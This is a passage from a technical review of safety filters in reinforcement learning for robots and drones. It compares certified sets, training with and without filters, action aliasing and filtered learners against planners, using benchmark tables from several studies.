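The comparison favoured the filters in some ways. The violation counts cover only the task training, not the 2 million steps spent beforehand on training the fallback policy. Oh and colleagues chose the threshold of the value-based filter by trying several and keeping the one with high returns and few violations. They gave the CPO network 64 neurons per layer and the SAC networks 256. The rollout filter's protection depends on accurate predictions, which are easier to obtain for a simulated car than for a real one.

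### The best policy inside a certified set

Yun and colleagues prove what a filter can achieve when it certifies only some of the safe policies:

best return among certified policies ≤ best return among safe policies

A safety filter does not lower the best performance a safe policy can achieve if the certified policies include one that is optimal among all safe policies. Otherwise, it does, and further training cannot close the gap.

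Suppose the drone in the earlier race to a wall 10 m away can brake at 5 m/s², but its filter relies on a fallback that brakes at only 3 m/s². The filter then certifies states with d ≥ v²/6 instead of d ≥ v²/10. The fastest certified flight accelerates to 6.1 m/s, then brakes at 3 m/s² and arrives after 3.27 seconds, which is 0.44 seconds later than the best safe policy. But if the drone's task is to hover 5 m from the wall, the weaker fallback doesn't lower the best performance available. A larger certified set improves that performance only if it adds states that are useful for the task.

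Yun and colleagues' method, PS2-RL, enlarges the set by training the fallback first. Engineers begin with a small base set, such as states close to a stable hover, and prove that a simple linear controller keeps the drone there. A policy then learns to reach this set quickly without violating the constraints. It earns a reward of βᴺ for arriving after N steps and nothing if it fails. With β = 0.99, the reward is 0.61 for arriving after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100.

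The filter is a backup CBF, described in the section on continuous filters. On the quadrotor, it simulates the learned fallback for two seconds. The fallback needs no separate proof, because the filter certifies only states from which the simulation safely reaches the base set. A poor fallback makes the certified set smaller, but the guarantee still holds if the model is accurate.

In the second phase, the task policy trains with the filter in place. The filter's quadratic program is differentiable, so the learner can calculate how a change to the proposed action would change the executed action.

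### A loop under a ceiling

Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 m, centred 2 m above the ground. The top of the loop was half a metre above the 3 m ceiling that the drone was not allowed to cross. Even a drone that followed the loop perfectly below the ceiling and flew along the ceiling for the rest would have a root-mean-square position error of about 0.19 m.

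They trained ten policies per method and tested each on 1,000 episodes. The position errors below are averages over the middle half of the ten policies.

| Method | Position error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL with learned fallback | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL with hand-designed fallback | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 1.99 m | 100% |
| CBF-RL | 3.71 m | 100% |
| SAC with high penalty | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
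| SAC with low penalty | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC with learned multiplier (Lagrangian) | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

Four methods had no unsafe episodes, but the largest error among them was more than six times the smallest. A perfect safety record therefore doesn't indicate how much a filter lowers performance.

The comparison between the two versions of PS2-RL is the most informative, because they differ only in the fallback. The learned fallback reached the base set safely from 84 per cent of the states relevant to the loop, compared with 60 per cent for the hand-designed one. Close to the ceiling, where it matters most that the filter lets the drone keep following the loop, the figures were 69 and 36 per cent. The learned fallback also reduced the position error by more than half.

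The other two filtered methods differ in more than the size of their certified sets. CBF-RL trains with a control barrier function and an extra reward for safe proposals. Its barrier for the quadrotor could correct thrust but not rotation, a serious handicap in a loop. The policy used with model predictive shielding trained without its filter.

The low-penalty learner crossed the ceiling in more than half its episodes and still tracked the loop less accurately than PS2-RL, so training must have left it well short of the unconstrained optimum.

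### How large the certified set can become

No reachability calculation exists for the ten-dimensional quadrotor model, so nobody knows what share of the model's maximal safe set PS2-RL certified. Yun and colleagues could compare the certified set with the maximal one for the lane-keeping vehicle from the section on penalties, because that vehicle has only three state variables.

At 5 m/s, the certified set of a fallback trained with a three-second horizon covered 98.18 per cent of the grid points that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability identified as safe. This is close to a perfect filter at that speed, but the comparison doesn't cover other speeds, and the filter could still lower performance if the best route passes through the remaining 1.82 per cent.

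The lane-keeping results came from a different fallback, with a one-second horizon. It certified 33 per cent of the tested region, compared with 23 per cent for a hand-designed fallback, and reduced the sideways error from 0.97 to 0.53 m. At least 0.35 m of error was unavoidable because the reference path leaves the lane, so the larger certified set removed most of the avoidable error. The error in holding the target speed rose from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s, but the reward gave speed much less weight.

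### Removing the safety layer

After training, Yun and colleagues also switched off the filter on the PS2-RL policy that tracked the loop best. The policy then crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of 49 cm at the highest point, and its position error rose from 0.50 to 0.84 m. It had learned to fly well with the filter's corrections but had not learned to stay below the ceiling without them.

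In the opposite test, the filter was added to a policy trained without any safety mechanism. No episode was unsafe, but the policy trained with the filter had 41 to 45 per cent lower errors in position, velocity and attitude than this one. Both policies used the same certified set, so their best achievable performance was the same.

The size of this difference is uncertain. The test used a single training run, chosen because it tracked well. The filtered policy also started from the unfiltered one and trained for another 1.5 million steps, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

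### Reducing conservatism

If conservative filters cause the loss, a more permissive one should recover it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tests this with a planner instead of a learner. The planner uses a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next from images, and the filters assess safety from a compressed internal description called a latent. Two filters blocked many safe actions and kept the planner from reaching most of its goals. A third, with a latent trained specifically for safety, let the planner reach as many goals as it did with no filter and prevented most contacts. But more episodes ended in contact with a wall under this filter than under the other two, so it may have been more permissive partly because it allowed unsafe actions.

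Better recovery manoeuvres can also help. Banerjee and Biswas replace the fixed fallback with a planner that looks for safe actions that also advance the task. They prove that an upper bound on the reward lost during recovery shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead. On the cart-and-pole task at the start of this section, their method earned 65 points and ordinary model predictive shielding earned 43, both far below CPO's 152.

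*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that uses a learned estimate of future corrections to reduce their total, rather than making the smallest correction now. But smaller corrections do not necessarily mean a higher return, because a correction can improve a poor policy.

Other designs adjust the filter to the situation. Elnagdi's fixed MPC shield must keep a minimum distance from up to four obstacles, and its solver can fail to find a plan when several are close. An adaptive version replaces these hard constraints with a penalty term for each obstacle, equal to a weight divided by the distance. A second learner, the supervisor, sets the weights and how closely the shield follows the task policy. The supervisor isn't given the goal's location. It receives a large penalty if the robot collides or gets stuck, and a smaller one for changing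 commands when obstacles are far away.

Elnagdi compared the methods in three simulated environments, with three training runs each. Unconstrained SAC reached the most goals but had many collisions. The fixed shield had no collisions but reached the fewest goals in the two harder environments. The adaptive shield reached more goals than the fixed one with almost no collisions, but partly because it gave up the hard constraint, so the result does not show that a filter with the same guarantee could do as well. Elnagdi's main measure, goals per collision, counts zero collisions as one, so the fixed shield scores no better than a method that reached the same number of goals with one collision.

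A filter can also become more permissive as it learns how the robot behaves. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) estimates properties the robot cannot observe directly and uses them to adjust its uncertainty margins. In simulation, this reduced violations while returns stayed competitive, but the theory bounds only the average cost of violations. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in most environments, its shield allowed about as many violations as an ideal shield that knew the true model. The ideal shield was less conservative and left the learner freer to explore.

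The shield that Heck and colleagues build step by step can also add permitted choices during operation without exceeding its risk limit. They prove that changing the shield after every step can allow unsafe policies, so updates must wait until an episode ends. The finished shield may still exclude the best policy within the limit, because a useless risky choice added early can use up the permitted risk and prevent a valuable one from being added later.

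## Whether the learner should train with the filter

Engineers can add a safety filter after training, use it during training and keep it afterward, or use it only during training. This choice partly determines how easily a learner finds a good policy under the filter.

### Three practices

Adding the filter after training is the simplest option, because engineers can train the policy as usual and change the filter later without retraining the policy. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) does this for a robot hand, freezing the task policies and training a filter on top of them in about four hours. During this training, a random weight between 0 and 2 sets how closely the filter must follow the policy. An operator can later adjust the same weight.

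A policy trained without the filter may learn a strategy that depends on actions the filter blocks. Kushwaha and Biron added filters to unconstrained learners after training. On cart-and-pole and quadrotor tasks, the filters barely reduced return. On two simulated running robots with a speed limit, they cut the average return from 7,267 to 543. Cost-trained learners earned about 2,700 on the same two running tasks with almost no violations, so the speed limit alone does not explain the drop.

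A policy that trains with the filter can adapt to it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and operation, because the policy then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) starts with a humanoid that already has a trained policy and a filter, and continues training the policy with the filter in place. The policy also receives a compact description of the current constraints as an extra input.

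Removing the filter after training saves computation on the robot but removes the safety guarantee. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that the filter makes the executed action safe, but that the actions the policy proposes may still be unsafe.

### Which action the learner stores

After each step, a learner stores the state, the action, the next state and the reward. An intervention creates a choice between two actions. Take the drone from the first section, which is 3.2 m from a wall at 5 m/s. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 4 m/s² and the filter allows only 1.9, the learner could store either number. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record:

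| Record | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nominal | Reward for the executed action |
| Adaption penalty | Nominal | The same reward minus a penalty for the intervention |
| Safe action | Executed | Reward for the executed action |
| Both | One record for each action | The nominal action's record includes the penalty |

On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn only from actions that the current policy chose. Suppose the policy draws its accelerations from a normal distribution with mean μ = 4 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. A basic on-policy update shifts the mean in proportion to

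A(a − μ)/σ²

where a is the stored action and A is its advantage, which is positive if the result was better than expected. A stored proposal of 4.5 gives a factor of 2. The executed action, 1.9, gives a factor of −8.4, because it lies more than four standard deviations from the mean and the policy would almost never have chosen it. If the result was disappointing, the update would push the mean strongly away from 1.9, towards even more dangerous accelerations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore say that on-policy learners must store the nominal action.

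Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC, can learn from actions that another controller chose, so the training data can contain either the action the learner proposed or the action the robot executed after filtering. These algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on executed actions, because otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that the robot never took.

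Kushwaha and Biron recommend training the critic on nominal actions. The policy learns to propose the actions that the critic scores highest, and a critic trained only on executed actions has no data on an acceleration of 4 m/s² in that state. In their tests, both methods gave the same results on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, one of the five learners trained on executed actions failed, while all five trained on nominal actions succeeded. One failed run is weak evidence, but training on executed actions was also about six times slower, because the filter had to correct every action used in the critic's targets.

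The textbook's objection is weak if the filter stays in place. The same filter will always correct a proposal of 4 m/s², so the proposal will lead to the outcome the learner recorded. The objection is serious if engineers plan to remove the filter, because the learner will have recorded a dangerous proposal as harmless.

### The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues

The best-known comparison from before 2025 is the 2023 benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues. Its two simulated tasks were to balance a pendulum upright and to hold a quadrotor at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it around in a vertical plane. The researchers tested five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. On each task, all the filters used the same precomputed safe set.

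Every filtered learner stayed safe throughout training, while the unfiltered ones still violated the constraints after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random actions verified as safe gave a higher average reward than projection or masking, and needed fewer interventions. Penalizing interventions improved both replacement and projection, and both then received more reward than the average unfiltered learner.

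Storing executed actions helped learners that used projection but harmed those that used replacement, especially with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the current policy is less likely to have chosen the stored action.

They also explain that projection did poorly because it puts the robot at the edge of the safe set, where fewer safe actions remain for the next step and small numerical errors can leave the filter's optimisation problem without a solution. Their masking method could represent the safe actions only as a box centred in the full range of actions, so its results are weak evidence about masking in general.

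Both tasks reward the robot for staying near the middle of its safe set. In a race, a drone gets more reward by flying close to the limits, and a random safe action could slow it down much more than a small correction would. The benchmark therefore does not show that replacement is the best choice for fast flight.

### A quadrotor trained through its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to ordinary training, separately and together:

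1. The filter corrects every action during training.
2. The reward falls by α‖u_nom − u‖², where u_nom is the nominal action, u is the executed one and α is a weight.
3. Each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

The main experiment simulated a Crazyflie, a small research quadrotor. A PPO policy set the thrust of all four rotors 50 times a second and had to fly a figure-eight in 5 seconds. The reward at each step was exp(−2e²), where e was the distance in metres from the reference position. Perfect tracking earned 1 point per step, or 250 in total, while an error of half a metre earned 0.61 per step. The position limits were 5 per cent tighter than the path, so no safe policy could reach 250.

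The predictive filter planned 20 steps ahead. The researchers trained each method five times and tested every policy from the same 100 safe starting points. The filter was on in every test, so it also protected the policies that had trained without one.

Filtering nearly eliminated violations during training, especially when combined with safe starts. The penalty made commands smoother and raised the return, and safe starts sped up learning. Using all three together gave the highest return and the fewest training violations.

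With all three changes, the drone violated a constraint on 0.22 per cent of training steps, compared with 82.8 per cent for ordinary training and 67.0 per cent for the best learner with a fixed penalty for violations. The violations that remained came from slack variables in the filter. The rates for unfiltered learners were high partly because the path itself crossed the limits and because episodes continued after a violation, so one long excursion could add many violating steps. No policy violated a constraint in the final tests with the filter on.

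The researchers then trained policies in a more detailed simulator and flew them on a real Crazyflie. The drone had to complete a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, and each policy flew it five times. The table gives the largest improvements from combining the three changes. For simulation, the second row uses whichever penalised learner did best on each measure; for the real drone, it uses the only penalised learner flown.

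| Compared with | Return, simulation | Rate of command changes, simulation | Return, flight | Rate of command changes, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +7.3% | −75% | +20% | −35% |
| Training with a violation penalty | +2.0% | −7.8% | +1.5% | +7% |

Most of the 20 per cent gain in flight disappears when the comparison is with a learner that trained without a filter but had a simple penalty for violations. That learner still worked well once it was given a filter, perhaps because it had already learned to stay away from the limits. The main benefit of the filter during training was therefore safety, with a small improvement in performance.

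Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the gain over ordinary training was larger in flight because the filter had to be more conservative there. Its model predicted the real drone less accurately, so it changed the behaviour of a policy that had not trained with it more. The filter allowed for the average model error plus three standard deviations, which was less than half the largest error measured, so the flights had no hard guarantee of safety.

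In the first simulator, each training step took five times as long with the filter as without it. The filtered learner reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps but still needed about twice as much computing time. The more detailed simulator was slow anyway, so steps without the filter were only 13 per cent faster. On a physical drone, where every step takes flight time and may cause a crash, needing fewer steps would matter more than the filter's computing time.

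The study provides little evidence about stronger cost-trained learners, and it doesn't show how one that adjusts its own penalty would have performed. The researchers also tried constrained policy optimization and an older method that corrects actions by looking one step ahead, but neither converged. They attribute this to the number of variables in the tasks and the difficulty of keeping the drone safe.

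### Action aliasing

Suppose again that the filter allows the drone to accelerate at no more than 1.9 m/s². Proposals of 2, 3 and 4 m/s² all lead to the same executed action, next state and reward, so the learner cannot learn from these results that 2 was almost safe and 4 was not. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

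Training with the filter can stop a policy from improving. Many algorithms adjust the policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If coasting is the best action but the policy proposes 4 m/s², an accurate critic gives the same value to every proposal above 1.9 m/s². The slope of its estimate is zero there, so the algorithm leaves the policy unchanged. Random exploration might eventually produce a proposal below 1.9 m/s², but not often if proposals stay close to 4 m/s².

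Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to train through a projection filter. In one, the filter is part of the environment, and an ordinary learner stores nominal actions. In the other, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the critic rates executed actions. As in the method of Yun and colleagues, the learner then differentiates through the filter, here by multiplying three slopes:

∇J = ∇π · ∇Φ · ∇Q

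Here ∇π measures how the network's parameters affect the proposal, ∇Φ measures how the proposal affects the executed action, and ∇Q measures how the executed action affects the critic's estimate.

When the filter is part of the policy, aliasing appears in the filter's gradient, ∇Φ. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of 4 m/s² towards the wall and 1 m/s² sideways, and the filter reduces the first to 1.9 m/s² and leaves the second unchanged. The policy can learn to steer, because a small change in the proposed sideways acceleration passes through the filter. But a small change in the proposed acceleration towards the wall doesn't affect what the filter executes, so ∇Φ is zero in that direction and the policy cannot learn to slow down, even if the critic correctly assigns a higher value to slowing down.

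The two designs have the same best achievable return, and for some algorithms they are equivalent throughout training. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for advantage actor-critic (A2C), which samples actions at random and estimates the value of states instead of actions. With A2C, both designs produce identical updates if they start from the same parameters.

Putting the filter in the policy differs from putting it in the environment for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy gives a single action for each state. If the filter is in the policy, the slope in the blocked direction is always zero, so the policy can get stuck. If the filter is in the environment, the slope comes from a learned critic, whose small errors can leave enough slope for the policy to escape.

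The experiments covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, navigation around obstacles and building energy management, with seven training runs per method. With TD3, putting the filter in the environment gave clearly better results on every task except the pendulum, where putting it in the policy did slightly better. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

### Penalising corrections

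The usual remedy is to subtract w‖u_nom − u‖² from the reward, where w is a weight. With w = 0.5, the penalty is 2.2 when the drone proposes 4 m/s² and 0.6 when it proposes 3 m/s², which favours proposals closer to the permitted range.

In principle, the penalty doesn't lower the best return available through a perfect filter, because the best safe policy proposes only safe actions and is never penalized. In practice, a policy that explores randomly around a limit will often cross it, and a heavy penalty can teach it to stay farther from the limit than necessary. Markgraf and colleagues found that large penalty weights could sharply reduce performance on the pendulum. On the navigation task, where the shortest routes pass close to obstacles, the penalty slightly lowered A2C's return.

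A penalty in the reward does not restore the missing gradient when the filter is part of the policy. Some researchers therefore add the size of the correction directly to the policy's training objective, but this moves the proposed action only to the edge of the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts future penalties from the proposed action, which can also move that action further inside the range. The second critic worked better on the three tasks where safety and performance mostly aligned, while the simpler method worked better for navigation.

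With the better of these two remedies, TD3 with the filter in the policy matched or outperformed TD3 with a penalised filter in the environment. But it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, and the comparison used the best of four weights for each task. An engineer who cannot do that much tuning has good reason to leave the filter in the environment.

Some learners do well without a penalty. In the FAITH method from the previous section, Zhang and colleagues train the task policy through the filter and add no safety term to its reward, so the learner does not have to trade task reward for safety. Their learner came within about 1 point of the optimum on the problem where the optimum is known. Aliasing therefore does not always prevent a learner from finding a good policy.

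### Learners that never started to learn

Kushwaha and Biron found a more severe case of aliasing when they trained SAC through a filter on two simulated cart-pole tasks. Four of the ten runs never learned and ended with returns between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. This happened even though their filter was part of the environment, a setup in which Markgraf and colleagues had found aliasing less harmful.

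The researchers examined the critic to find out why runs stalled. In a stalled run, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the action range to one executed action. The critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. The policy therefore had almost no slope to follow, even among actions the filter would have left unchanged.

They then divided the correction by half the action range, squared it, and subtracted 0.3 times the result from the reward used to train the critic. All four stalled runs recovered, with returns between 134 and 137 and no violations, and the healthy runs were unaffected. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.3, one run recovered only partially. The recovery supports aliasing as the explanation, but 0.3 may not suit other robots because the researchers chose it on this task.

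Researchers who saw only the low return in these runs might blame the filter for being too conservative and loosen it, when a small penalty would have solved the problem.

### Removing the filter after training

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, aim to train a policy that no longer needs its filter. They work with humanoid robots, whose noisy position estimates and limited onboard computers make a filter difficult to run. During training, a control barrier function corrects the policy's velocity commands, and the policy receives an additional reward:

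r = min(∇h · v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

Here h is the distance to the obstacle, v is the proposed velocity and v_safe is the corrected one. Both parts are zero for a safe proposal. Otherwise, the first part measures how much the proposal violates the barrier condition, and the second penalises the correction by at most 1 point.

Suppose the robot is 1 m from an obstacle, α = 1 and σ = 0.5. The filter limits its approach to 1 m/s. A proposal of 3 m/s loses 2 points for breaking the condition and almost 1 for the correction, while a proposal of 1.1 m/s loses about 0.14 in total. The policy therefore learns how unsafe each proposal was, which it would not learn from the filter alone.

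Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives its success rate in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

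With the filter removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy that had never had one, because it had learned to rely on corrections. The barrier reward prevented most of this dependence, but it worked almost as well without a filter in training. The success rates were 92.7 per cent with the filter in training and 91.9 per cent without it, a difference of 8 environments in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Training with the filter had a clearer benefit when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. With no filter in operation, the policy trained with the filter then succeeded in 91.7 per cent of environments, compared with 87.6 per cent for the one trained without it.

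Even with the barrier reward, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. The policy had learned to avoid most collisions, but it did so less reliably than the filter.

The researchers also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and tested the real robot without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when its velocity command would have driven it into them. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, but with a policy trained without the method, it caught its feet on them and stumbled. These tests show that the learned behaviour can carry over to hardware, but they do not give a failure rate.

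Other studies show how much the outcome depends on the task. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulated figure-eight, every policy violated the constraints once the filter was off, although heavier correction penalties reduced the violations. Yun and colleagues trained a drone to loop under a ceiling, and without its filter it crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes. Without the filter, Kushwaha and Biron's penalised SAC policies were unsafe in no more than 2.1 per cent of episodes on each quadrotor task, but in 15.3 and 29.5 per cent on the two cart-and-pole tasks.

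Those quadrotors rarely flew near the limits their filter enforced, whereas the looping drone's reference path went above the ceiling. A policy is most likely to need its filter when the task keeps drawing the robot towards a constraint, which is also when a filter failure would be most dangerous. Engineers can reduce this dependence by penalising the filter's corrections during training and still keep the filter in operation. That combination had the highest success rate in Yang and colleagues' navigation test.

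## Whether filtered learners fly better than planners

The last two sections compared filtered learners mostly with other learners, but an engineer who already has a working planner will want to know whether a filtered learner would fly faster or crash less. Most of the evidence on very fast flight comes from drone racing, where the learners had no filter.

### Learned control against optimal control on a race track

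Song and colleagues trained a policy to fly through a series of gates as quickly as possible. Its reward at each step was

r = ‖g − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖g − pₖ‖ − 0.01‖ωₖ‖

where g is the centre of the next gate, pₖ is the drone's position and ωₖ is its rotation rate. A drone that gets 20 cm closer to the gate earns 0.2 points, minus a small penalty for rotating. The policy also gained 10 points for finishing and lost 10 for a collision, so it was a cost-trained learner.

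The researchers compared it with two optimal control methods. One used MPC to track a precomputed time-optimal trajectory, and the other used contouring control. All three methods used the same simple model of the drone for planning or training. The table gives each method's average lap time and success rate. In simulation, each method started from 50 random positions.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
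|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with the simple model | 4.92 s; 44% | 5.03 s; 76% | 5.14 s; 100% |
| Simulator with realistic aerodynamics | No lap time; 0% | 5.34 s; 20% | 5.26 s; 100% |
| Real drone | No lap time; 0% | 5.54 s; 50% | 5.35 s; 85% |

The learned policy was the slowest of the three when the simulator used the simple model. It was the fastest only when the drone behaved differently from that model.

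The real flights also show how much speed a planner can lose in exchange for reliability. According to Song and colleagues, every flight of the reduced-thrust trajectories that Foehn and colleagues had planned succeeded, with an average lap of 6.12 seconds. The learned policy was 13 per cent faster but failed in 15 per cent of its runs. That trade-off is good for a race, but an operator who must avoid crashes might still choose the planner.

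### A better objective

The learner could have won because it optimised better or because it optimised a more useful objective. Song and colleagues tested the first explanation by training a policy on the same tracking objective as MPC. Learning was not the better optimiser, since the policy followed the reference less accurately than MPC did and both failed in the realistic simulator.

They then trained two policies with the same learning algorithm but different objectives, keeping the drone's properties fixed. The policy trained to track the trajectory failed in the realistic simulator, while the one trained on gate progress passed every gate. It also flew closer to the centre of each gate, which left more room for error.

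When a drone falls behind schedule, the reference position moves too far ahead of it, so a tracking controller may command a manoeuvre the drone cannot perform, or cut a corner and hit a gate. A policy rewarded for gate progress has no schedule to follow. Song and colleagues conclude that splitting the task into planning and control limits what a controller can do, and that learning performs better because it avoids the split. Classical optimal control cannot optimise their gate-progress objective directly, because that objective is nonconvex.

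*Race to Recovery* describes a similar case in the racing game Gran Turismo, where a policy trained with a reward for progress along the track and a penalty for hitting walls reached superhuman lap times. Contouring control has much the same aim but uses a planner.

Song and colleagues tested only one track in detail, so their explanation may not extend to every flying task. Still, it gives reason to think a learner could keep its advantage with a filter, since a filter need not change the objective. However, a filter also reintroduces a model of the drone, and the optimal controllers failed because of model errors.

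### Races against people

In June 2022, Song and colleagues raced their policy against three professional pilots, who had practised on the track for a week. The policy set the fastest lap times, but it had a shorter reaction time than the pilots and a motion-capture system that measured the drone's position.

A race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed many of these advantages. The organisers designed the track and supplied the drones, which had a single forward-facing camera. TU Delft, a Dutch university, reports that its drone won the contest for autonomous drones and then a knockout tournament against human pilots, beating three former world champions. It reached 95.8 km/h. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning sent commands to the motors without a conventional controller in between. When *Science Robotics* published the system in October 2026, 张 (2026) reported in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*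 that the network issues 500 commands a second on a small onboard chip.

At a 2026 drone racing contest in the United States, every team received the same drone, with one camera and no GPS. A Czech team reached the top ten, according to Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*.

Victories like TU Delft's show that a learned controller can fly a real drone at its limits with modest sensors. They are weaker evidence that learned controllers outperform planners, because the teams also use different vision systems and state estimators. Racing also rewards speed so heavily that a team may accept crashes no delivery company would tolerate.

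### What remains when conditions are equal

Even a direct comparison can favour the learner without anyone intending it. Kunapuli and colleagues surveyed studies of quadrotors following trajectories and found three common inequalities:

- **Objective.** Training adjusts the learner to the objective used in the test, while engineers often tune the conventional controller by hand.
- **Practice.** The learner often trains on the same kind of trajectory as in the test, while engineers tune the conventional controller near hover.
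- **Future reference.** The learner may receive the next few points of the trajectory, while many versions of the geometric controller omit the terms that use this information.

They removed all three in a simulation comparing a learned policy with a geometric controller. Each had to guide the tip of a rigid arm on a quadrotor along looping curves, starting away from the curve and receiving its next ten points. The table gives the average position error over 1,000 trials for several versions.

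| Controller | Tuned or trained on | Future points | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Curves | Yes | 11.7 cm |
| Learned | Hovering | Yes | 17.2 cm |
| Learned | Curves | No | 40.6 cm |
| Geometric, automatic tuning | Curves | Yes | 13.6 cm |
| Geometric, automatic tuning | Hovering | Yes | 15.3 cm |
| Geometric, hand tuning | Curves | Yes | 16.7 cm |

Under equal conditions, the learner led by 1.9 cm. With the hand-tuned controller, its lead would have been 5 cm, and if the learner had been trained only on hovering, the geometric controller would have done better.

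The average also doesn't show how the errors changed over time. The learner corrected the initial error faster but kept a small permanent offset. The geometric controller was slower, but its error shrank to zero, so the learner does better in short tests but the geometric controller does better in long ones.

This mattered when the drone had to catch a ball. With 0.79 seconds to reach it, the learner caught 65 per cent of balls and the geometric controller 30 per cent. With 1.53 seconds, the figures were 100 and 49 per cent. With 1.99 seconds, both caught nearly all of them.

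Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller earns a higher reward than the learned controller on the reward they used for tuning, but their results support this only for the quadrotor with an arm, where the geometric controller averaged 13.8 out of 15 and the learned controller 13.6. On an ordinary quadrotor, the learned controller scored 14.2 and the geometric controller 13.4. The learned controller also had a smaller position error there, at 11.9 cm compared with 15.8 cm.

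The learner's results depended heavily on its simulator. When the test included motor delay and thrust limits, a policy trained without them had an average error of 86 cm, compared with 23 cm for the geometric controller tuned without them. Including these effects in training and tuning reduced the error to 16 cm for the policy and 18 cm for the controller.

All of these tests took place in simulation, and neither controller had to avoid obstacles. Still, dodging a tree that has just come into view is more like catching a ball than following a long curve, so a learner may have an advantage in fast flight through clutter.

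### Fast flight through clutter with a filter

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* is the most direct comparison between a filtered learner and a planner. Its policy receives a 100-by-60-pixel depth image, the drone's velocity, orientation and altitude, and the direction of the goal. It outputs a proposed thrust and orientation 100 times a second, and a standard flight controller carries them out.

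The researchers trained the policy in simulation with 1,000 drones at a time. They rewarded progress along the shortest collision-free route, because a reward for approaching the goal in a straight line can trap a drone in a dead end. They calculated this route from a complete map, which was available only during training. They also penalised velocities that violated a barrier condition.

The researchers added the filter after training. It applies a higher-order CBF to the drone's acceleration, using the nearest obstacle point the depth camera has detected. Each correction takes about 0.09 milliseconds to compute.

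The benchmark had 16 simulated courses that the policy had not seen, each 64 m long. Twelve contained cylinders, frames and thin poles, and four contained irregular, randomly generated obstacles. Every method made 160 attempts at each target speed. An attempt succeeded if the drone finished within 5 m of the goal without a collision.

| Target speed | Ego-Planner | NavRL | YOPO | DiffPhys | Filtered learner |
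|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 70.62% | 43.12% | 26.88% | 70.62% | 96.88% |
| 5 m/s | 0.62% | 5.00% | 21.25% | 55.62% | 96.25% |
| 7 m/s | 0% | 3.12% | 10.62% | 57.50% | 73.75% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 0% | 6.88% | 51.25% | 56.88% |

NavRL, YOPO and DiffPhys are other learning-based systems. YOPO chooses among a fixed set of short manoeuvres, and DiffPhys trains by differentiating through a physics simulator.

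DiffPhys never flew much faster than 3 m/s, although its success rate at a target speed of 9 m/s was close to the filtered learner's. The filtered learner averaged 7.58 m/s on its successful flights at the highest target speed. A success rate at a target speed is therefore of little use without the drone's actual speed.

### Was the planner tuned for those speeds?

Ego-Planner succeeded 113 times at 3 m/s but only once at 5 m/s. The filtered learner succeeded in 154 of its 160 attempts at 5 m/s, so the courses were flyable at that speed. The researchers attribute the planner's drop in successes to the time it needs for mapping and replanning.

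That explanation is plausible, but the delay probably doesn't come from calculating the trajectory, which took under a millisecond on average in the developers' own tests. Building the map from depth images and following the finished trajectory could add much longer delays. Unsuitable settings for clearance, acceleration or planning distance could also cause such a fall.

The study gave every method the same target speeds but does not report tuning Ego-Planner separately for each one. For the learner's indoor flights, however, the researchers used networks trained for 3, 5 and 7 m/s. Kunapuli and colleagues warn about this kind of unequal tuning, but their results cannot show how much of the 96-percentage-point gap better Ego-Planner settings would have closed.

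An engineer could also fly the planner more slowly. At 3 m/s, Ego-Planner matched DiffPhys, so a delivery service that can fly slowly has less to gain from the learner than the results at higher speeds suggest. But even at 3 m/s, Ego-Planner failed in 29 per cent of attempts, compared with 3 per cent for the filtered learner.

### How much the filter contributed

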